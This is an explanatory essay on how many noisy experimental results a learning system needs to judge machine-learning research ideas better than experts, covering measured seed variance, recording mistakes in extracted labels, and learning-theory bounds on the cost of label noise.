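# How many noisy experimental results a learner needs to judge research ideas better than experts

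## The question: when does learning from results beat expert judgment?

Research judgment is the ability to predict which research ideas will work, or which of two ideas will work better, before testing them. Machine-learning researchers usually call it research taste. They value it because a plausible idea may take an afternoon to write down but months of work and computing to test.

The word "taste" often covers more than prediction. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares how well language models and human researchers design experiments, also counts choosing interesting problems and interpreting results as taste. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) calls similar decisions research and separates them from engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and the oversight of training runs. Prediction is the part of taste that an experiment can show to be right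 or wrong.

Experienced researchers have some ability to judge which research ideas are better. A model can learn to do this by training on the recorded results of past experiments, but in some of those experiments the worse idea came out ahead. How many results does a model need before it judges ideas better than the researchers do? Most of what we need to answer this comes from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that relates the amount and quality of data to the accuracy a learner can reach.

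### Judgment as a prediction problem

A forecaster reads a description of an idea, or of a pair of ideas, and predicts the experiment's result. The prediction is then scored against the actual result.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of such problems, which will serve as a running example. Each item contains a research goal, descriptions of two methods that aim at it, and a record of which method won. One item compares two jailbreaking techniques, which are ways of getting a language model to produce output that its developers trained it to refuse. The goal is a high rate of successful attacks on three benchmarks, and the winner is the technique with the higher success rate on more of them. A learner (any program that improves its predictions from examples) studies 6,000 pairs with their winners, then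 guesses the winner of a new pair.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) defines the same task in symbols. Given a goal *g* and two ideas *h*_A and *h*_B, the learner has to predict a label *y*, which equals 0 if A beats B on the goal and 1 otherwise.

The two datasets take their winners from different sources, which affects how far to trust them. Wen and colleagues pair two ideas only if the same paper tested both. Different papers may use different settings or prepare their data differently, so an idea may win because its team had a better set-up. Mule and colleagues take their winners from public leaderboards, where the two methods in a pair can come from different teams, so their comparisons carry this risk. But they keep only pairs whose scores lie roughly one, two or three standard deviations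 apart on the leaderboard, which at least leaves out the near-ties.

A learner can also judge ideas one at a time, as "worked" or "failed", but then someone has to choose a threshold for success, whereas in a comparison the threshold is the rival idea's result. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, asked AI agents to propose small experiments and state in advance the threshold each result had to pass. Four of the proposals on one paper tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed. The fourth set it at 8 points and failed, although all three reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis.

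### True verdicts and recorded ones

An outcome label is the recorded verdict of an experiment, such as "A beat B" or "worked". The true verdict is the one that unlimited, correctly run repetitions would give. Suppose that in a single run of each, jailbreak A succeeds on 62% of prompts and jailbreak B on 60%, so the label is "A beat B". If unlimited repetitions would average 59% for A and 61% for B, the true verdict is "B beat A" and the label is wrong.

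The harm from wrong labels depends on how the errors arise. In the simplest case, symmetric noise, a label is equally likely to be wrong whichever idea is better, so a single number, the flip rate, fully describes the noise. Comparisons fit this case fairly well because the order of the two methods is arbitrary. If a coin flip decides which is A and which is B, an error in favour of A is as likely as one in favour of B.

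Verdicts on single ideas don't have this protection. A bug is much more likely to make a good idea fail than to make a bad one succeed, so good ideas are recorded as failures more often than bad ideas are recorded as successes. A researcher who runs an experiment five times and reports only the best run creates the opposite imbalance. Noise of this kind is class-dependent, and describing it takes two numbers. The false-success rate is the chance that a bad idea is recorded as working, and the false-failure rate is the chance that a good idea is recorded as failing.

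Systematic error is worse than either, because the chance of a wrong label depends on features of the idea. Wen and colleagues had a language model extract results from papers, and its most common mistake was to misread whether a higher or lower score was better. A high attack success rate is good for an attack but bad for a defence. A program that always treated higher as better would reverse the label on every pair of defences, and a learner trained on its output would prefer weak defences. Ten times as many examples would only make the learner more confident in that preference, because these errors don't cancel out as random ones tend to.

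Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. Here, that accuracy is relative to the best possible judge with the same information, because even that judge would get some pairs wrong when descriptions leave things out. When Mule and colleagues checked their automatically written summaries by hand, they found one that omitted the special loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) introduced by the idea. Nobody could have taken that loss function into account from the summary alone. Excess error is how much more often a judge errs than the best possible judge. If the best possible judge gets 20 pairs in 100 wrong and the learner gets 28 wrong, the learner's excess error is 8 percentage points.

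The expert prior is what experienced researchers believe about an idea's prospects before they see its results. In the estimate, it is another predictor with its own error on the same pairs.

### Whether scarce feedback can teach judgment

Some researchers hold that taste is largely a learned skill rather than something mystical. They compare a beginner's intuition to an untrained neural network, whose parameters start out poor and improve as it sees examples of ideas and their outcomes. A related account treats research as exploration, which means trying things to find out what happens. People plan the next trial better when they have rules of thumb about which trials tend to be useful, which they build from earlier experiments they have run, read about or heard about. On this account, taste grows with the number of experiments a person has observed and how much they learn from each.

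If that is right, a machine should have an advantage, since it can take in more experiments than anyone could in a career. Wen and colleagues start from this hypothesis, and models that they and others fine-tuned on records of which ideas won predict better than they did before fine-tuning. Reading records in the prompt also helps. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to forecast how much changes to a training or inference recipe would help, with and without records of earlier experiments in the prompt. Across five research settings, the records raised the average rank correlation between forecast and measured gains from 0.506 to 0.774, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means none. In one setting, reinforcement learning for code, 34 records were enough to raise it from 0.48 to 0.62.

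The finding supports the claim that seeing the results of past experiments improves forecasts of new ones, even for a model already trained on a great deal of text about machine learning. It does not show that 34 results can teach judgment, because the model had that earlier training and each setting used only one fixed division into records and test cases.

Skeptics agree that taste comes from feedback but doubt that there is enough of it. The comparison with a neural network also supports their view, because the network in question gets very little data. A single experiment can return an answer in hours or days, but it may take months to find out whether a project was worth choosing, and the answer is often ambiguous. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls taste probably the hardest research skill to develop, and in the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*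 he blames "such a slow feedback loop". *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* similarly argues that models lag on long-term research taste because an agent has to steer so much of its own exploration before it gets any feedback.

Olah's remedy is to list problems that seem important and have a mentor rate each from one to ten. The ratings come quickly, but they are the mentor's prior, not results. A learner trained only on these ratings would end up agreeing with the mentor even where the mentor is wrong. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) has the same limit. It is a benchmark of 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research, where the correct answer is the proposal that experienced safety researchers prefer. It is a reasonable test of whether a model shares those researchers' preferences, but a model gets no credit for being right where the researchers are collectively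 wrong, so showing that a learner has overtaken them requires outcome labels.

Outcome labels are expensive. The 2,653 experiment records that Wang and colleagues used took 171,862 hours on H100s, Nvidia processors that many laboratories use for training. That is about 65 hours a record, ranging from 16 hours for changes to how a finished model runs to just over 400 for reinforcement learning on code. Nearly all the pretraining experiments used models of under 200 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, ten thousand labels at the average of 65 hours each would cost roughly $1.6 million. Published papers are a far cheaper source, but researchers seldom publish a method that lost to its baseline, so published failures poorly represent the failures that occurred.

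Researchers' rules of thumb also become less reliable as a field moves on, or when they are applied in a new setting. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a simple statistical method forecast the effect of a change from the most similar past experiments. It predicted that a variant of an optimizer called Muon would improve a small language model, Nanochat, by 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. The variant instead made Nanochat, whose standard recipe already used Muon, worse by 0.036. A language model with no experiment records had predicted that the variant would make Nanochat worse by 0.035.

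Evidence from 2026 suggests that much depends on the quality of the feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn measure a researcher's taste by how much computing their experiments use to reach a given score. Their best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But they chose tasks with quick scoring and little noise, and did not test the choice of problem. When they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Kanke's agents predicted better than a base rate would, but their reading and literature searches gave them no measurable advantage over a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals. The agents had no chance to learn from their own earlier forecasts, so this result doesn't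 show whether seeing more outcomes would help.

Both camps think judgment comes from seeing how ideas turn out. They disagree mainly about quantity, since one thinks the available results are enough and the other doubts it. Neither position means much without an estimate of how many results a learner needs.

### Steps of the estimate

In the running example, experts judge each pair of machine-learning methods on what they already know, so the estimate holds their error fixed. The learner's error starts higher and falls as it gets more outcome labels. The crossing point is the number of labels at which the learner's expected error drops below the experts'.

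1. Measure the noise. Repeat a sample of the recorded experiments with fresh random seeds, see how often the winner changes, and work out from this how often a single recorded verdict is wrong.
2. Convert the noise into lost data. Ten thousand labels with errors in them teach a learner about as much as some smaller number of clean labels, and learning theory gives the exchange rate.
3. Allow for uneven errors and for comparisons. False successes and false failures may differ in frequency, and "A beat B" carries different information from "A worked".
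4. Measure the experts. Give experienced researchers the same descriptions that the learner gets, and correct their scores for wrong labels in the test, which would otherwise count some of their good calls as mistakes.
5. Compute the crossing point. If systematic error keeps the learner's error above the experts' however many labels it receives, there isn't one.

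## Measuring how often an experiment gives the wrong verdict

Two training runs of the same method on the same data rarely end with the same score. Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed, so changing the seed usually changes the score. When two methods are close in quality, this variation alone can make the worse one score higher.

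### From spread to flip rate

Suppose method B's average score over unlimited runs is higher than method A's by a true gap of *g* points. Scores from single runs vary around their method's average with a standard deviation of *s* points. A researcher runs each method once and records the one with the higher score as the winner.

The recorded difference, B minus A, averages *g*. Its variance is the sum of the variances of the two runs, 2*s*², so its standard deviation is *s*√2. The label is wrong whenever the difference comes out below zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of that is

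η = Φ(−*g* / (*s*√2))

where η (eta) is the flip rate and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

The two jailbreaks from the earlier example had true success rates of 59% and 61%, a gap of 2 points. If single runs also have a standard deviation of 2 points, then *g* = *s* and the flip rate is Φ(−0.71), about 24%. Averaging *k* runs of each method divides the standard deviation by √*k*, so with four runs of each, it halves and the flip rate falls to Φ(−1.41), about 8%. Doubling the gap would have the same effect. If the gap were half the standard deviation of a single run, comparing one run of each method would give the wrong winner 36% of the time.

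The factor of √2 applies when the noise in A's score is independent of the noise in B's. If both methods are tested on the same questions, some of the noise is shared and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so it is better to measure the standard deviation of the difference directly.

A dataset contains pairs with many different gaps, so its flip rate is an average. Suppose the methods' true scores also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation *t*. The average flip rate for two methods drawn at random is then arctan(*s*/*t*)/π, with the angle in radians. This rate is 25% when true scores vary only as much as repeated runs do, and about 8% when they vary four times as much. Most wrong labels fall on nearly tied pairs. A researcher who picks the wrong method from such a pair loses little, but the wrong label still affects a learner that counts every label equally.

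### Estimating the flip rate without knowing the truth

Nobody knows the true gaps, but a researcher can repeat a sample of comparisons with fresh seeds and count how often the winner changes. If errors are symmetric and independent, two labels for the same pair disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Either the first is wrong and the second right, with probability η(1−η), or the reverse. The disagreement rate is therefore

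*D* = 2η(1−η), which gives η = (1 − √(1−2*D*))/2.

If the winner changes in 25% of repeated comparisons, the flip rate is about 15%. It is higher than half the disagreement rate, 12.5%, because in about 2% of pairs both labels are wrong and so agree. The equation also has a solution at 85%, but that would mean experiments are wrong more often than right.

Estimating the flip rate takes a fairly large sample. If the winner changes in 25 of 100 repeated comparisons, the 95% range for the flip rate is about 9% to 21%. At the average of 65 H100 hours per record that Wang and colleagues reported, 100 repeats would take 6,500 H100 hours and cost around $16,000, about 1% of the cost of ten thousand labels.

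The formula also assumes the same flip rate for every pair. Suppose half the comparisons are never wrong and the other half are wrong 30% of the time, for an average of 15%. Repeated labels would disagree in 21% of cases, and the formula would return 12%. Variation between pairs always lowers the estimate. If the scores are available, it is safer to estimate *s* from them and calculate a flip rate for each gap size.

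Error rates are harder to measure for verdicts on single ideas, because the share of ideas that are good, the false-success rate *a* and the false-failure rate *b* are all unknown. Running each idea twice gives only two independent measurements, how often both runs succeed and how often they disagree, which are too few to determine all three. Suppose half the ideas are good and both error rates are 15%. Both runs succeed for 37% of ideas, both fail for 37%, and they disagree for 26%. The same three percentages would result if 67% of ideas were good, bad ideas never succeeded, and good ones failed 26% of the time.

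A third run separates the two cases. In the first, 31% of ideas succeed three times and 31% fail three times, while in the second the figures are 28% and 34%. Three runs give three independent facts, enough to solve for the three unknowns if errors are independent and good ideas succeed more often than bad ones. Statisticians call this way of inferring error rates from agreement among several imperfect verdicts the Dawid-Skene approach. Because the figures differ by only 3 points, it would take something like a thousand ideas to tell these two cases apart with confidence.

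The alternative is to include ideas whose true verdict researchers already know. An unchanged copy of the baseline under a new name is not an improvement, so the share of such copies that get the label "worked" estimates *a*. Researchers can estimate *b* in the same way, using improvements that many teams have reproduced. But well-established improvements tend to be large, so their failure rate probably underestimates *b* for ordinary ideas.

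### Errors that every repetition shares

Repeating an experiment reveals only errors that vary between repetitions. Most methods have settings that someone must tune, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. If a team tunes a method once, happens to choose poor settings and then runs it ten times, those settings affect all ten runs.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, worked out how much this limits the value of repetition. If the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ, the variance of an average over *k* runs is

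*s*²/*k* + ρ*s*²(*k*−1)/*k*.

The first term shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, but the second approaches ρ*s*². Suppose the gap is one standard deviation, the correlation is 0.5, and the shared part of A's error is unrelated to B's. Ten correlated runs of each method then bring the flip rate down to 17%, whereas ten independent runs would bring it down to about 1%. Adding more correlated runs can't get it below about 16%.

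They also tested this by averaging up to 100 runs that shared the same tuned settings. When only the starting values of the parameters changed between runs, the average was at best about as precise as the average of two fully independent repetitions. When the data split and the other random choices changed too, it was as precise as the average of between 2 and 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. Few teams run fully independent repetitions because each one requires tuning again. 100 of them took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for 100 runs with shared settings.

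A bug in the code for one method is the extreme case. Every repetition contains the bug, so the winner never changes and the disagreement formula gives a flip rate of zero, even if that verdict is wrong.

### Measured variation

Bouthillier and colleagues studied five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in images, two tests of language understanding, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each. The choice of which examples went into training and testing changed the scores most. The model's starting weights usually contributed less than half as much variance, and tuning contributed about as much as the starting weights.

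They then compared the noise with progress on public leaderboards, where the average published improvement was about twice the standard deviation of a single run. The gap formula gives a flip rate of 8% for an improvement of that size when each method is run once. The true figure was probably higher, since researchers are more likely to publish a result when luck has enlarged it.

The simulations also covered a stricter rule, which calls a new method an improvement only if a single run beats a single run of its rival by the typical published margin. The rule found an improvement in about 10% of cases where there was none (the false-success rate) and missed about 75% of real improvements (the false-failure rate). The second rate is much higher because the threshold is high compared with most real gains.

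For language models, the most systematic measurements concern the choice of training text. Developers usually train small models on each candidate text, then train the large model on the text that did best. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice by training 1,050 models on 25 mixtures of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds each. Even at the largest size, accuracy across runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some mixtures. If two mixtures both had a standard deviation of 2 points and were really 2 points apart, a single run of each would rank them in the wrong order 24% of the time.

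Ranking the mixtures by one run at 150 million parameters picked the winner at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs. The other 20% includes both verdicts flipped by noise and pairs whose order changes as models grow. Repeating the small experiment would not correct the second kind of error. The full 20% is still the relevant error rate for a learner that gets its labels from small models and must predict results on larger ones.

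The figure depends heavily on the test. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) breaks the same comparison down by benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the small models' scores identified the right winner in 93% of pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they did so in 46%, slightly worse than a coin toss, because models of that size can barely do the task. Scoring GSM8K by how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of by whether its own answer was correct, raised the figure to 77% without any extra training.

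Their explanation fits the gap formula. The ratio of the spread between models to the noise within a run accounted for 63% of the variation in how reliable the benchmarks' verdicts were, while neither quantity alone predicted reliability well. They also found a way to estimate the noise from a single run. They trained ten models that differed only in their starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the data, and compared this variation with the fluctuation among the last saved copies of a single run. Benchmarks that were noisy by one measure were usually noisy by the other, so a team without the resources to repeat its training can at least tell which benchmarks are noisiest.

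A model's score can change from one run to the next without any retraining, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The spread was largest on two competition sets with only 30 and 40 questions, where one more correct answer adds about 3 points. With this much noise, two models whose true scores differ by 5 points have a flip rate of 24% to 41% if each is run once. With ten runs each, the minimum the researchers recommend, the flip rate falls to between 1% and 23%. Running the same model on different computing clusters also changed its score by as much as 8%, which repeated runs on a single cluster would not reveal.

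Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower task, can be just as erratic. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new datasets because the scores would not improve. They then retrained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or training recipe. Given the runs' standard deviation of 4.4 points, comparing a single run of each method would pick the wrong winner 16% of the time if the true difference were 6.3 points, their largest effect, and 30% of the time if it were 3.2 points. They calculated that detecting these differences reliably would take about 11 and 40 seeds per method, respectively.

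With only three runs, however, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points if the scores are normally distributed. They may not be, since two runs scored nearly the same and the third scored far lower. In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt required, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. If one run in three scores 8 points lower for this reason, the better method will lose whenever its run is affected and its rival's isn't, which happens 22% of the time whether the true gap is 3 points or 6.

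The tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn chose for their fast and precise scoring are among the least noisy. They repeated 24 experiments nine times each with fresh seeds. Even a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average score would have missed the recorded score by about 0.21 of a step, where a step is the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. If the noise follows a bell curve, the flip rate is about 9% for two experiments half a step apart. The real rate is likely to be higher, because an AI agent wrote the code for each experiment and Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure how much the score would change if the agent rewrote it.

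The best human researchers in that benchmark used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied from run to run, and they later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models in the comparison, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

### Recording mistakes

An experiment can give the right result and still get the wrong label if someone copies the result into the dataset incorrectly. This kind of error does not depend on the seed, so repeating the experiment does not reveal it.

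Wen and colleagues had people check their automatically extracted test pairs against the original papers. After the reversed metrics mentioned earlier, the most common mistakes were numbers that were wrong or did not appear in the paper. Some comparisons were also unfair because one of the methods was included only to mark the best or worst possible result. After the first check, new annotators reviewed a random sample of 400 pairs and found mislabels in 11%. By the fourth such round, the rate had fallen to 2.5%. Nobody checked the 6,000 training pairs this way, so their error rate may well be above 11%, although some mislabels may leave the winner unchanged.

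The labels come from a majority vote over at least three benchmarks, which reduces only random errors. If each of three benchmarks independently picks the wrong winner 24% of the time, the majority is wrong about 14% of the time. But if all three use the same metric and the program treats worse scores as better, all three will pick the wrong winner. The only way to find such mistakes is to check a sample of labels against their source, which takes much less work than repeating the experiments.

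If random errors and recording mistakes occur independently, at rates η₁ and η₂, the final label is wrong when exactly one of them has occurred, since a second reversal undoes the first. The total error rate is η₁(1−η₂) + η₂(1−η₁). With rates of 8% for random variation and 11% for recording, about 17% of labels are wrong.

For unchecked labels taken from published papers, an error rate of 17% is a reasonable starting assumption, but not a measurement. Voting over benchmarks should lower the rate and publishing lucky results should raise it. Nobody has repeated enough of the experiments to find out which effect is larger, so the table gives a wider range. Calculated entries use the formulas above with one run of each method unless the table states otherwise.

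| Type of experiment | Plausible flip rate | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Average published improvement on five older tasks | 8% | Calculated from the noise and gains that Bouthillier and colleagues measured |
| Single idea that must beat its rival by a typical published margin | False successes 10%, false failures 75% | Simulated by Bouthillier and colleagues from measured noise |
| Choice of training text for a 1-billion-parameter model, from one small run of each | 20% | Measured by Magnusson and colleagues; includes the effect of model size |
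| The same choice, judged on one benchmark | 7% (ARC Easy) to 54% (GSM8K) | Measured by Heineman and colleagues; includes the effect of model size |
| Fine-tuning recipes 3 to 6 points apart | 16% to 30% | Calculated from only three runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos |
| Mathematics tests, models 5 points apart | 24% to 41%; with ten attempts each, 1% to 23% | Noise measured by Hochlehnert and colleagues; gap assumed |
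| Small experiments with precise scoring, half a typical step apart | 9% or more | Noise measured by Jaffe and Sherburn; gap assumed |
| Recording mistakes in winners extracted from papers | 11% early in checking, 2.5% in the last round | Mislabels measured by Wen and colleagues; assumes that each reverses the winner |
| Unchecked winners from published papers, all errors together | 10% to 25% | Assumed |

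## How random errors raise the number of results needed

A learner can still find a good way to predict winners when some labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random and affect fewer than half the labels, but it needs more labels to do so. If every label has the same chance η of being wrong, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(1−2η)². If η is 17%, the starting assumption for unchecked results from papers, the learner needs about 2.3 times as many labels as it would without errors.

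### Why wrong labels hide good rules

A rule here is any fixed way of predicting the winner of a pair from the pair's description, such as "choose the method with fewer settings to tune". Suppose a learner wants the rule from a list of candidates that gets the fewest true verdicts wrong. It has only the labels to go on, so it picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, calculated what happens to these counts when some labels are wrong. A rule that gets a share *e* of the true verdicts wrong can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, with probability *e*(1−η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1−*e*)η. The total is

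η + *e*(1−2η).

A perfect rule disagrees with the share η of labels that random errors have flipped. If η is 20%, it disagrees with 20% of the labels, while a rule that gets 10% of the true verdicts wrong disagrees with 26%. A real difference of 10 points therefore shrinks to 6. The share of the real difference that remains, here 0.6, is called the signal factor and equals 1−2η.

Wrong labels shrink the average gap between these two rules but leave the sampling error about the same. Over 100 labels, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 3 points, whether the labels are all correct or 20% of them are wrong. The average gap is more than three times that size with correct labels, but only about twice that size with the noisy ones. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so to make up for an average gap that is 0.6 times as large, the learner needs 1/0.6²,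 or about 2.8, times as many labels.

Angluin and Laird turned this argument into a guarantee. If one of *N* candidate rules is perfect, it is enough to have

*m* ≥ 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1−2η)²)

labels. Here *m* is the number of labels, ε is the highest error rate that is acceptable in the chosen rule, and δ is the acceptable risk that an unlucky sample leads the learner to a worse rule than that. The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm.

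The proof uses a threshold halfway between the perfect rule's expected disagreement rate, η, and the lowest expected rate of any unacceptable rule, η + ε(1−2η). The learner can go wrong only if the perfect rule's observed rate is above the threshold or an unacceptable rule's is below it. Either requires a deviation of at least ε(1−2η)/2, and a standard inequality bounds the chance of that by exp(−*m*ε²(1−2η)²/2) for each rule. Summing this bound over all *N* rules and keeping the total below δ gives the formula.

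With a million candidate rules, an acceptable error rate of 10%, a 5% risk of failure and a flip rate of 17%, the formula gives about 8,000 labels. A trillion rules would multiply this by only 1.8, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of rules.

The learner can count disagreements without knowing the flip rate η, and choosing how many labels to collect requires only an upper limit on it. Angluin and Laird also show how to find such a limit from the labels themselves. A perfect rule disagrees only with wrong labels, so the lowest disagreement rate among all the rules is an estimate of η. This checks the flip rate without repeating any experiments, but if none of the rules is perfect, the estimate will be too high because it includes the best rule's own mistakes.

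### With and without a perfect rule

For clean labels, Angluin and Laird require only (1/ε) ln(*N*/δ) labels, or 168 in the same example. Most of the gap between 168 and 8,000 comes from the proof rather than from wrong labels. The proof treats each rule's count separately, but the learner only needs to know which of two counts is lower.

Compare the perfect rule with one that gets 10% of the verdicts wrong. On the other 90% of pairs the two rules give the same answer, so whatever the label is, it adds the same amount to both counts. Only the pairs on which they differ matter. On those, at a flip rate of 17%, the label favours the perfect rule 83% of the time. It is like tossing a biased coin to find out which side it favours, which takes a number of tosses proportional to 1/(1−2η)². The learner gets a toss only when it meets a pair on which the rules differ, about one pair in ten, so the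 total is proportional to 1/(ε(1−2η)²), with ε in place of ε². Worked out in full, this comparison shows that

*m* ≥ 2 ln(*N*/δ) / (ε(1−2η)²)

labels are enough, or about 770 in the example. Laird had already found a bound that grows with 1/ε in 1987.

Most learners don't choose from a finite list. A rule that adds up weighted features, for instance, can have any weights. The effective dimension *d* then takes the place of ln *N*. It is roughly the number of independent quantities that the learner has to estimate, so about 50 for a weighted sum of 50 features. Learning theorists usually measure it by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples to which the rules can give every possible combination of answers. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends Laird's result to any set of rules for which this dimension is finite.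 When one of the rules is perfect, the number of labels needed is of order

*d* / (ε(1−2η)²),

give or take constants and logarithms.

If none of the rules is perfect, the comparison gets harder. Suppose the best available rule gets 20% of verdicts wrong and a rival gets 30% wrong. The rival's excess error is again 10 points, but the two rules could now differ on as many as half of all pairs, with the best rule right on 30% and the rival right on 20%. Most of these differences cancel out. Even with clean labels, the learner would be judging a coin that lands 60–40, and it would need about five times as many labels as when the best rule was perfect. As the acceptable excess error gets smaller, this disadvantage grows, and in general the requirement is of order

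*d* / (ε²(1−2η)²).

van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, prove a bound of this kind for a learner that changes the penalties to allow for wrong labels. With clean labels, a learner would charge a rule 1 for each disagreement and 0 for each agreement. At a flip rate of 20%, theirs charges 1.33 for a disagreement and gives a credit of 0.33 for an agreement. A rule that is right about a pair then pays 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33, or zero on average, and a rule that is wrong pays 1 on average, just as with clean labels. But the possible charges now lie 1.67 apart instead of 1, so the averages vary more from sample to sample. Bringing that variation back down takes 1.67², or 2.8, times as many labels, the same multiplier as before.

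Strictly speaking, predicting research outcomes belongs to the harder case, because descriptions leave out information that no rule can recover. How much this matters depends on how often the best possible judge is close to guessing. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) covers the cases in between. If the best judge is right at least 80% of the time on every pair, and the learner's rules include that judge, the number of results needed is still proportional to 1/ε and only about 1.7 times as high as with a perfect rule. If the best judge is close to 50–50 on many pairs, the number approaches the 1/ε² figure. For an excess error of 5 percentage points, the two formulas differ by a factor of 20, far more than plausible uncertainty about the flip rate would cause.

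### Why a better method can't remove the penalty

The results so far show how many labels are enough, but a better method might need fewer. Establishing the 1/(1−2η)² factor therefore also requires proofs that no method can avoid it.

Massart and Nédélec prove a lower bound on excess error. For any learner, there are some distributions of examples for which the excess error after *n* labels is at least of order *d*/(*n*(1−2η)), if *n* is large enough. This error is measured against the noisy labels, which shrink the real difference to 1−2η times its size. Dividing by 1−2η again gives the excess error against true verdicts, which is therefore at least of order *d*/(*n*(1−2η)²). Massart and Nédélec's upper and lower bounds differ by at most a logarithmic factor, and they show that this factor is mostly unavoidable for some sets of rules, including weighted sums of features.

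Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, reach a similar result by counting information, and extend earlier bounds by Simon and by Aslam and Decatur. A learner needs a certain number of bits to pick one rule out of many clearly different ones. Dividing that number by the most bits a label can supply gives a lower limit on the number of labels needed. When two methods are equally likely to be the better one, a clean label carries one bit about the true verdict, a label with a flip rate of 20% carries 0.278 bits, and one with a flip rate of 40% carries 0.029. The last two differ by a factor of 9.6, close to the factor of 9 from squaring their signal factors. The limit applies even to a learner that has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the errors arise.

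In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) prove a weaker result that covers a very wide range of learning problems. They show that the penalty is at least 1/(1−2η), which is a factor of 2.5 at a flip rate of 30%, compared with 6.3 for the squared version. They did not know whether the gap in the general case came from their upper bounds or their lower ones. For the kind of prediction considered here, the proofs by Massart and Nédélec and by Gentile and Helmbold support the squared penalty.

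All of this depends on the errors being random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that a learner can become arbitrarily accurate despite random errors if the flip rate stays below one half, but that when an adversary chooses the errors, the share of corrupted examples is essentially a floor on the learner's error rate. Systematic errors can do similar damage without an adversary. In an example adapted from Angluin and Laird, 10% of pairs compare defences and are mislabelled 60% of the time, while the other pairs are mislabelled 48% of the time. A perfect rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that gets every defence comparison backwards but is otherwise perfect disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner that counts disagreements will prefer it, even though fewer than half the labels are wrong overall.

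### What a noisy label is worth

The multiplier can also be read as an exchange rate. A label with flip rate η is worth about (1−2η)² of a clean one.

| Flip rate | Signal factor | Labels needed, relative to clean labels | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.2 times | 8,100 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 17% | 0.66 | 2.3 times | 4,400 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 times | 3,600 |
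| 25% | 0.50 | 4 times | 2,500 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 times | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times | 400 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 times | 100 |

When one of the rules is perfect, going from entirely clean labels to noisy ones can increase the number of results needed by up to twice as much as the table shows. This is because the learner can rule out a rule after a single contradicting label only if the labels are clean.

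Unchecked results from papers have an error rate of 10% to 25%, which multiplies the number of results needed by 1.6 to 4. Repeating 100 comparisons only partly narrows this range. In the earlier example, it gave an error rate of 9% to 21%, so the multiplier could still be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.

Reducing the flip rate helps most when the rate is high. Going from 45% to 40% cuts the number of results needed by three quarters, but going from 10% to 5% cuts it by only about a fifth. A laboratory whose results are barely better than chance would gain more from slightly more accurate measurements than from doubling the number of experiments.

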